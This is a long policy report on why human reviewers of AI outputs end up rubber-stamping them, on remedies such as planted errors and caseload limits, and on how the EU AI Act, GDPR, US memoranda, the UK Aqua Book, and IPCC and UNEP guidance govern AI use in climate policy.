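A reviewer who does well on test cases can still end up rubber-stamping AI outputs, that is, approving them without exercising judgement. This usually happens without anyone intending it, when an office changes its caseload or how it rewards staff and careful review gradually becomes the harder choice. The evidence comes mainly from software firms, welfare offices, police forces and industrial plants, not from climate ministries.

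### More outputs than reviewers can read

The best measurements come from programming. In many software firms, a colleague reads each proposed change to the code before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year.

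By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent of changes.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each reviewer's attention seems to have been more or less fixed, and most of the extra work went through without close review. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

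The study doesn't show that the software got worse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it. The main difference from climate policy is that programmers can test a change and undo it the same day, while a ministry that approves weak briefings may not find out for years.

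Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Developers who used them had no less difficulty keeping up, according to the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

An office can at least decide what happens to outputs nobody has read. UNEP's methane flags, for example, have no effect until an analyst confirms them. If UNEP instead sent every notice that nobody had stopped within 30 days, a huge number would go out unreviewed because of its backlog.

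### Approval is quicker and safer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many of them processed notices without proper review, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

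A caseload can limit refusals even if nobody sets a target. An analyst might have seven hours to review 60 AI ratings of climate plans. Approving a rating takes her five minutes, but refusing one takes 35 because she has to write a report. Approving all 60 would take five hours, and each refusal adds 30 minutes, so she has time for four. If six ratings are wrong, she can't refuse them all without working late or skimming the rest, however good she is at finding errors.

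Rejecting a recommendation can also be risky for a career. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

Suppose an official expects four times as much trouble for refusing a correct output as for approving a wrong one. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, refusing is better for her only when p > 4(1 − p), which means p is above 80 per cent. If both errors do equal harm to the public, she should refuse whenever p is above 50 per cent. She will therefore approve outputs that she thinks are 50 to 80 per cent likely to be wrong.

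### Rare errors and fading skills

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem among people who supervise automatic controls in industrial plants. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator to handle the rest, which often includes emergencies.

Citing experiments on attention, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

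Someone who reviews documents has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit doesn't directly apply. But it is still hard to stay alert for rare errors, and errors become rarer as the AI improves. UNEP's methane analysts reject most flags, so they expect errors. A reviewer of NASA's more selective alerts might see only one error in three months and get little practice at recognising errors.

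Skills also fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. This matters because an operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The first people to monitor an automated plant learned by running it by hand, but their successors can't learn that way. INPE's specialists, who label satellite images by eye, would probably be good reviewers of an AI that replaced them, but people hired ten years later might never have drawn a deforestation map themselves.

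Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

### Review of a choice already made

In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

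A late review can leave a reviewer with little practical power to reject a plan, even if she has the formal authority. Suppose a ministry asks a specialist to review an AI-drafted emissions plan a week before the UN deadline, after the minister has announced the target. Rejecting the plan would mean missing the deadline and embarrassing the minister, and nobody has prepared an alternative. The specialist might have rejected the same plan two months earlier, but now she will probably ask for small changes and sign. Anyone who reads the file later will see only that an expert approved the plan.

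### Do oversight policies ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do.

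An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials who do use their discretion often make matters worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police, by contrast, trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement.

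Green's second criticism is that these policies legitimise flawed systems. Officials who have doubts about an algorithm can approve it anyway because a person will check it. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and if it can change one, the court's worries about errors remain.

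Green concludes that if an algorithm needs a significant number of overrides before anyone trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is too strong for detection systems. UNEP's methane AI is useful even though most of its flags are false, because an analyst can reject a false flag much faster than she can search a whole satellite scene. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions of how people will behave, which a reviewer has little way to check. His argument therefore applies more to officials who review economic projections than to satellite analysts.

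### The nearest person takes the blame

When a system fails, the reviewer may have to answer for decisions that other people made. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had limited control over the technology, and so protects its reputation.

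One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the press soon focused on the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had not recognised the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving.

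Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She doesn't claim that operators are always blameless or always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public.

A forecaster who had ten minutes to approve an AI's decision not to issue a flood warning could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. These zones tend to form after highly publicized accidents, but most wrong approvals never come to light. Approving an output can therefore be the safe choice for a reviewer's career, even though a wrong approval can end it. Fear of such an accident is unlikely to keep reviewers careful, because on an ordinary day they get into trouble for refusing outputs.

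### What a reviewer provides besides accuracy

Even if review removes few errors, there are other reasons to involve a person. A farmer who is refused a loan can appeal to a bank officer, who can reopen the case if the software overlooked a permit. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know how to use it. This is a good reason to make appeals easy, but not to abolish them. Appeals also help an office find mistakes, and the EDPS recommends collecting complaints to look for patterns across groups of people. Naming a responsible official achieves little if she can't reverse the decision, because she then takes the blame for a system she doesn't control, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

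People may also have information that the system lacks, as Malawi's officials did when the harvest failed. Green himself cites an evaluation of a tool that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. The staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms either. He proposes that before an agency adopts one, it publish a written justification, including evidence that the planned human review works, and wait for public approval. UNEP could cite the false flags its analysts have rejected as evidence. Most climate ministries would have nothing comparable, so a strict rule would keep out useful tools along with bad ones. A ministry could partly satisfy the rule by running a trial in which the AI's outputs have no effect and counting how many errors its reviewers catch.

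### Seven remedies and the evidence for them

The EDPS lists a dozen common assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong. These include the assumptions that a human operator has the authority to decide, that the operator knows what to do, and that people and machines work better together. It then recommends measures but gives no figures for how much each one reduces errors.

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer has the best experimental support. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, calls it promising, although it can increase total errors when the AI is very accurate. It also leaves a record of how often reviewers give way to the AI. If an analyst's first answers differ from the AI's in 15 cases out of 100 and her final answers differ in only one, she gave way 14 times, and the office can check who was right. The method requires a task that she can do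 without the AI, such as looking for a plume in an image, which rules out calculating an optimal carbon price for the rest of the century.

Airports use planted errors through a technology called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of dangerous items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners alert. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Airports largely avoid this problem because a planted weapon doesn't look like a fault in the scanner. To a reviewer, a planted error in an AI's advice looks like the AI's own mistake, so an office should reveal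 each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. It should also make sure that no planted error affects a real farmer or company.

Whether a second reviewer helps or harms depends on how disagreements with the first are resolved. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct outputs.

| Rule for overturning an output | Errors left per 1,000 |
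|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| One reviewer decides | 68 |
| Either of two independent reviewers can overturn it | 101 |
| Two independent reviewers must both reject it | 34 |
| Both must reject it, but their judgements have a correlation of 0.5 | 51 |

Requiring agreement works well because two independent people rarely make the same mistake about a correct output. If their judgements are correlated, most of the benefit disappears. The EDPS describes two versions, one in which the second person checks the first person's decision and one in which they work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. On these figures, the parallel version is better where time allows. Both versions double the amount of reviewing, a serious drawback for an office that already has too much to read.

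Limits on caseload address that problem directly. No experiment here measures their effect, but the software company's figures suggest what happens without them. An office can time a careful check, work out how many its staff can do in a week, and wait to act on the remaining outputs until someone is free to check them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which work may go through without human review. For large volumes, the EDPS accepts that people may have to review only a sample, but warns that they will find errors only after they have caused harm, and that errors in the other cases may go unnoticed.

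Some agencies require staff to give written reasons for overriding an algorithm and to get a supervisor's approval. Green says researchers still need to evaluate this requirement. It can discourage overrides because it applies only to them. A fairer version would also require reasons for a random tenth of the recommendations that staff accept. Language models can now write a plausible justification in seconds, so agencies should also require something an auditor can check, such as which satellite images the reviewer opened.

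The evidence for protecting the power to refuse comes from cases where it was missing, such as the Polish job centres. An office could abolish individual targets for speed or for agreement with the AI, and require any manager who reverses a refusal to sign the reversal. Such rules may not be enough if staff know what management wants. The EDPS notes that professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending study tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

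Outside auditors can report problems that an office would prefer not to know about. The EDPS wants them to examine both the software and the reviewers' workload, training and freedom to disagree. It also describes a proposal by Laux, a researcher on AI governance, to rotate reviewers and auditors so that they don't become too close to the institution. An audit can reveal rubber-stamping, but someone in the office still has to reduce the caseload or change the incentives that caused it.

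### What a 1 per cent override rate means

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The rate could be that high because the tool was good or because officers had stopped thinking about its advice. A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, since the American judges who often rejected the algorithm's advice were mostly wrong to do so. If a manager responds to a low override rate by setting a minimum, reviewers can meet it by overturning recommendations at random.

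Planted errors can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 AI outputs and override ten, and a later check finds every override justified. Each office also mixes in 40 planted errors, which don't count towards the override rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Estimated real errors in the 1,000 outputs | 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11 | 10 / 0.1 = 100 |
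| Real errors that got through | about 1 | about 90 |

Office A has a good system and attentive reviewers, while office B has a poor system and reviewers who pay little attention. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 40 planted errors, and office B's true catch rate could be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent. Even at 24 per cent, its reviewers would have missed about three-quarters of its real errors.

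The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. An office that plants only obvious mistakes, such as a country with negative emissions from cars, will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. It can get more realistic examples by reusing errors that auditors or appeals have uncovered.

### When waiting for a reviewer does more harm

Review takes time, and in an emergency the delay may do more damage than the errors it prevents. Bainbridge held that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When people have several minutes, they can follow practised routines, but they can't make well-informed decisions straight away. Bainbridge noted that operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their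 shift to get a feel for what it is doing.

Few decisions in climate policy are that urgent, but flood protection comes close. Automatic action is better than waiting if

p × D > (1 − p) × s × F

Here p is the probability that an alarm is real, D is the damage that the delay causes if the alarm is real, s is the share of false alarms that a reviewer would stop, and F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

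For example, suppose 60 per cent of flood alarms are real, and an hour's review of a real alarm causes $200,000 of extra damage. Waiting then costs an average of $120,000 per alarm. Suppose also that the reviewer would stop 80 per cent of false alarms. If the response is to close a flood barrier, and closing it needlessly costs $50,000 in shipping delays, review saves only 0.4 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $16,000 per alarm, so the barrier should close automatically. If the response is to release water onto farmland, and doing so needlessly costs $2 million, review saves $640,000 and is worth the wait. The formula leaves out real alarms that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Including them would strengthen the case for acting automatically.

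Automatic action is most suitable when people can reverse it or pay for the damage. An operator can reopen a barrier within hours, and a government can compensate a farmer for a flooded field, but it cannot compensate a family for a death. The later review can also become a formality unless the reviewers have the power to order compensation and change the trigger. Since real emergencies are rare, an office can examine every automatic action instead of a sample. It should also examine floods that set off no alarm.

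An approaching climate summit is a weaker reason to skip review, because governments know the date long in advance. A ministry can schedule the review early enough that it could still choose a different plan.

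## What do laws and official rules require?

A ministry that schedules its review early usually does so by choice, because few laws require it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and most advice on climate policy falls outside that class. Such advice is covered mainly by official guidance, which a ministry can ignore without breaking the law.

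### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

If a water company uses AI to detect dangerous pressure changes in its mains, the Act calls the system's developer the provider and the company the deployer, and gives them different duties.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

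Article 26 requires the water company to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Much of this data has to come from deployers. If the water company replaces its pressure sensors and accuracy falls, the provider may not find out unless the company reports it. Malawi's drought insurance failed in a similar way, because nobody had the job of telling the modellers about the new maize.

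Together, these articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. The Act does less to ensure that oversight works in practice. It sets no limit on how many outputs one person may review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could train its staff, give them a stop button and still leave them only 15 seconds per alert, and an inspector would have to argue that this wasn't "effective" oversight. The Act does require two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

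These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

### Which climate uses are on the list?

Annex III has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. None of them is climate or the environment, so a climate use is high-risk only if it falls under one of the eight.

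| Use of AI | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting dangerous pressure in water mains | Yes | Safety component in the supply of water |
| Cutting off part of the grid to prevent damage | Yes | Safety component in the supply of electricity |
| Forecasting electricity demand | Probably not | Doesn't directly protect the grid or people |
| Deciding where to send rescue crews in a flood | Yes | Dispatch of emergency services |
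| Forecasting the flood | No matching entry | A forecast doesn't dispatch anyone |
| Checking a farmer's subsidy claim by satellite | Doubtful | Only "essential" public benefits count |
| Detecting methane leaks | No matching entry | |
| Recommending a carbon price or drafting an adaptation plan | No matching entry | |

The entry on infrastructure covers only safety components, including those for water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's preamble, these directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property. Systems that monitor water pressure are one example. An AI system that plans where to build wind farms isn't a safety component, even though it could affect the electricity supply much more than a pressure alarm could.

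Farm payments are the hardest case. The preamble's examples of essential benefits include health care, social security and housing assistance, which people depend on in a crisis. A payment for late mowing seems different, even if a small farm relies on it. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk. These can help with borderline cases but can't add an entry to the list. The Commission has a separate power to add uses, but only under the eight existing headings, so it couldn't add advice on a carbon price. The Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to do that.

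The Act exempts even a system with a listed use from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. A supplier could argue that software for sorting flood relief applications only prepares the official's work. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals.

Leaving policy advice off the list is defensible, because Annex III mainly protects people from decisions that they would find hard to contest, such as a refusal of benefits. A carbon price goes through a cabinet and usually a parliament, and journalists and opposition parties can attack it. But they can't challenge assumptions they don't know about, and in the earlier example even the minister didn't know that somebody had chosen a discount rate. The Act encourages organisations to apply its high-risk requirements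 voluntarily to other systems. A climate ministry that wanted a ready-made standard could start with Article 14.

### A right for individuals, not for everyone at once

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is broader in one respect, because it is not limited to a list of uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

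The Article 22 right to human intervention belongs to an identifiable person about whom somebody has made a decision. A carbon price raises every household's heating bill, perhaps by hundreds of euros a year, but the government sets it without processing data about any particular household. A resident can't demand human intervention in her share of a national target. Article 22 also applies only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and a minister nearly always signs the decision in climate policy.

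Article 22 of the GDPR can apply when a policy leads to decisions about individuals. Suppose software refuses a farmer's environmental payment because of a satellite image, and nobody looks at the case. Article 22 is relevant because the image is linked to a named farmer and losing the payment has a legal effect on her. If a company owns the farm, Article 22 generally isn't relevant, because the GDPR protects people and not companies.

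European data protection authorities have said that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Adding an official who approves every refusal is therefore not enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing an automated score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. The same argument might apply to a company that supplies deforestation flags to European banks, although a flag about land is less clearly a judgment about a person than a credit score is.

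### Washington removes the environment

The United States has no general AI law of this kind, but the White House budget office gives federal agencies instructions on AI. In March 2024, its memorandum M-24-10 set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The definition of safety explicitly included the climate and the environment, and gave irreversible or significant environmental damage as an example. In April 2025, under a new president, the budget office replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category called "high-impact" AI.

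| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before use, in a real-world context | Before use, reflecting expected real-world results |
| Independent review | A separate evaluation by staff who didn't develop the system | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human review of risks at least once a year | Continuous, for performance and adverse effects |
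| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without extra oversight | Agencies ensure oversight suited to high-impact uses |
| Environmental harm | Named in the definition | Not named in the definition |

The practices changed less than one might expect from the politics. Both memoranda require training for the people who oversee a system, and both let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing. The larger change for climate policy is in the last row. Suppose an agency relies on AI to decide whether to drain a wetland. In 2024, the risk of irreversible damage to the wetland would have been enough to trigger the minimum practices. Under the 2025 definition, the agency would have to find an effect on something else, such as human health, public safety or critical infrastructure. Both definitions cover AI that controls a dam.

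Both memoranda also apply only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that asks a language model to compare five adaptation plans can say that the comparison was one input among many. The agency may be right, but a reviewer would need to find out whether the comparison determined its choice.

The memoranda are instructions from the president's budget office, and agencies must follow them. They aren't statutes, so a later administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress, as happened in 2025.

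### Britain's rules for models

British guidance applies directly to the carbon price because it covers analysis in general, not just AI. The Treasury published the Aqua Book in 2015, after errors in financial modelling forced ministers to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. It assigns separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and an assurer who confirms that it was adequately checked. The amount of checking should be proportionate to what depends on the result.

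Under the Aqua Book's RIGOUR standards, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, uncertainty-managed and robust. Several of these standards would have helped our minister. To manage uncertainty properly, an analyst has to tell her how much the price depends on the discount rate. Grounding the analysis in reality includes challenging the assumptions of both the analyst and whoever requested it.

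Language models have trouble meeting the first standard. A spreadsheet always gives the same answer for the same numbers, but a chatbot may give a different one each time, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the following month. An assurer can use a log to see what happened but may not be able to reproduce it. For important numbers, it is safer to have the language model write a program that does the calculation, because an assurer can test the program and repeat its results.

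The Aqua Book is guidance that departments are expected to follow, but a citizen generally can't overturn a policy just by showing that officials skipped a step.

### What IPCC authors may use AI for

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for 195 governments, has more research to read than any ministry. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), the literature on climate change doubles about every five to six years, so it more than doubles during one seven-year assessment cycle. Members of a steering committee wrote this briefing for a workshop in Reading, England, in February 2026, and the IPCC has neither endorsed nor reviewed it.

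So far the IPCC's most concrete rules on AI cover only its report on climate change and cities. The scientists who lead the report and their support staff issued a guidance note that makes authors fully responsible for their text. Authors may use AI to translate, search for papers or organise data if they document the use and check the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table sorts tasks into permitted, use with caution and prohibited. Each chapter team must submit a form declaring its use of AI, and the support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

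These rules mostly allow AI where a person can check the output, but a person can only partly check a search. Suppose software screens 50,000 papers and rejects 45,000. The authors would need 83 hours to read the remaining 5,000 abstracts at a minute each, and they still wouldn't know how many relevant papers the software had rejected. They could estimate that number by reading a random 1,000 of the rejected abstracts, which would take another 17 hours. If two of those are relevant, the software has probably missed around 90 in all. The authors would then have to decide whether that is acceptable, and whether the missing papers come mainly from one region or language.

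Enforcing the ban on AI-written text is harder. If the support staff rely on detection software, they will have the same problem The Irish Times had at COP31, when detectors disagreed completely about one document. The declaration form depends on authors' honesty, although a scientist who signs a false declaration risks her reputation.

The briefing also lists things that AI "cannot do", such as judging the quality of a study or assigning the IPCC's confidence ratings. It presents these limits as inherent in how the systems work, so gradual improvement would not remove them. This is a bold prediction, given that the briefing also says new capabilities emerge monthly. A better argument for the ban is that governments and readers need to know which people vouch for a finding, which would be true even if AI wrote better summaries than scientists do.

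The committee members recognize the danger of rubber-stamping. They asked the workshop at what stage human oversight becomes overwhelmed, and how to stop authors from accepting AI outputs by default because there is too much material or too little time. They also asked how a finding produced with AI in 2026 could still be reproducible in 2029. The guidance note's declaration form records that a team used AI, but this doesn't resolve these questions.

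### Why the IPCC needs 195 governments to agree

*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) says that a comprehensive AI policy for the IPCC is difficult to adopt because it needs the consensus of member governments in a plenary session. A handful of countries can therefore block it, even for reasons unrelated to AI.

They also argue that the IPCC does more than summarise papers. Hundreds of researchers work out a shared understanding over several years, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In later UN climate negotiations, delegates rarely dispute what their governments have already approved. AI might produce a good summary much faster but undermine the process that leads governments to accept it.

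Buck and colleagues describe four possible futures as thought experiments, not predictions. In one, AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, and authors become verifiers who manage the agents. In another, people come to trust AI summaries more than human ones, and groups with political agendas publish "shadow" versions of IPCC reports based on the same papers. The other two involve caution among researchers and a public backlash against AI.

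The shadow reports are a good argument against simply banning AI. If anyone can generate a rival assessment in an afternoon, authors will have to explain why theirs is better. Buck and colleagues ask whether each chapter team should produce an official AI version and justify where its own chapter differs. This would leave a useful record of human judgment, but they warn that it could be exhausting and demoralising. Because of automation bias, authors would also do better to write their own version first and compare the two afterwards.

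In February 2025, IPCC governments approved a workshop on new technologies such as AI, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In March 2026, in Bangkok, the IPCC's scientific leadership included AI among twelve proposed topics for a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records considerable agreement on the subject of AI itself. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines. Russia wanted to stop authors from using AI as an authoritative source, and Iraq favoured AI because it could save time.

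The governments nevertheless failed to start the review, because they disagreed about who should prepare it and by when. Germany, Brazil, Russia and many others wanted a task group. India and Saudi Arabia opposed setting one up before there was a fuller list of members' own proposals. The governments ended the session by deciding to consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate".

The next meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, went worse overall. Governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the chair suspended the talks. But members did agree on "a new process" to ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to an IPCC statement quoted in Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). This is less than the comprehensive policy that Buck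 and colleagues had in mind, and it doesn't by itself settle which uses are allowed. AI is evidently not the most divisive item on the agenda, though, since governments reached agreement on it and not on a publication date.

Guidance can also be issued without going through the plenary. The guidance note for the cities report came from the people running that report. In Bangkok the IPCC's legal officer suggested that changes in practice or guidance could address all twelve topics, though she thought an amendment would handle conflict of interest better. Guidance is quicker to write and update than a rule that needs consensus, but different teams may adopt different rules, and Buck and colleagues warn that the public would notice. The cities report will be an early test, since governments are due to consider it in Singapore in March 2027.

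### UNEP's reports, the modellers and the COP31 pledge

UNEP was stricter about its Global Environment Outlook, a periodic assessment of the state of the environment. For the seventh edition, experts had to draft all text, research and graphics themselves, and could not put AI-generated text into their manuscripts. According to the IPCC workshop briefing, any other use of generative AI needed UNEP's approval in advance and disclosure in the publication. Advance approval gives UNEP a chance to stop a bad use, whereas a declaration like the IPCC's only reveals it afterwards. However, advance approval also creates more work for the people who review the requests.

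The same organisation lets AI search satellite images for methane on a huge scale. The two positions are consistent because a methane plume is much easier to check than a fluent paragraph on biodiversity loss.

UN bodies also have common principles for the ethical use of AI, such as doing no harm, using AI only where it is necessary and proportionate, and keeping it under human oversight. These are too general to specify how many plumes an analyst should check. More specific advice may follow for the models behind carbon prices. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), an association of research groups that build such models, has set up a working group to develop formal guidance on AI in their research, as announced in IAMC's *New Scientific Working Group*. The pledge that Türkiye drew up for COP31 made AI one of the summit's priorities, but it is voluntary and doesn't oblige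 any country to check an AI output before using it.

Setting the rules side by side shows a gap between those with legal force and those that reach policy advice:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it reach advice on a carbon price? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers in the EU, by law | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about individuals, by law | No |
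| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, by executive instruction | Only if AI is a principal basis and the effects are of a listed kind |
| Aqua Book | UK departments, as guidance | Yes |
| IPCC note for the cities report | Authors of that report | Only the science that the advice cites |
| UNEP guidance for its Outlook | Contributors to that report | Only the science that the advice cites |
| COP31 pledge | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No specific duty |

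The EU's yearly quality assessment of its farm monitoring is an exception because it is binding and measures how often the system is wrong. The EU's carbon market is an older and stricter example.

### How auditors check a tonne of carbon

Power stations, steelworks and other large installations in the EU's Emissions Trading System must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An operator that under-reports saves money, so the EU requires several layers of checks on reported emissions.

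The operator first needs a monitoring plan that the national authority has approved. For a gas-fired power station, the plan might specify which meter measures the gas and how accurate that meter must be. Emissions are roughly the energy in the fuel multiplied by a standard amount of carbon dioxide per unit of energy. After the year ends, an independent verifier examines the operator's emissions report, usually visits the site, and traces some figures back to meter readings and invoices. Someone in the verifier's firm who took no part in this work reviews it before the firm issues its opinion. A national accreditation body checks that the firm is competent and impartial.

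The rules also define how large an error must be to matter. The threshold is 2 per cent of reported emissions for installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, and 5 per cent for smaller ones. A power station that reports a million tonnes therefore has a threshold of 20,000 tonnes, which is worth €1.5 million at an allowance price of €75. A factory that reports 40,000 tonnes has a threshold of 2,000 tonnes.

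An operator must correct every error the verifier finds, even those below these thresholds. The thresholds determine whether any uncorrected errors prevent the verifier from declaring the report satisfactory, though smaller errors can also count as material because of their nature. Without a satisfactory report by the deadline, the operator can't transfer its allowances, and the authority can estimate its emissions, erring on the high side.

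### Could someone audit AI advice in the same way?

An auditor could check parts of this oversight. She could confirm that the references in a briefing exist and support its claims, that the validation file describes tests someone ran, and that the model in use is the version they tested. She could also rerun calculations, read the logs of what reviewers opened, and plant errors. None of this would require her to know the right carbon price. A ministry could also borrow the institutional design: a method approved in advance, an outside auditor, a colleague who reviews the auditor's work, and a body that can withdraw her licence.

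The numerical threshold works poorly for advice, because errors in advice don't add up to a single total as tonnes of emissions do. In an emissions total, a 2 per cent error means the same thing wherever it occurs. But in a briefing with 120 references, a 5 per cent threshold would allow six invented ones, and the whole recommendation might rest on one of them.

An auditor could instead call an error material if correcting it would change the recommendation. The earlier measure costs $20 today and is estimated to prevent $100 of damage in 2100. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, it is worth taking if it prevents more than about $56 of damage, so the error would be material if the true figure were $50 but not if it were $90. At 2 per cent, the threshold rises to about $87, so a much smaller error would be material. The auditor can work this out only after the minister has chosen a rate, which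 is another reason to put that choice to her first.

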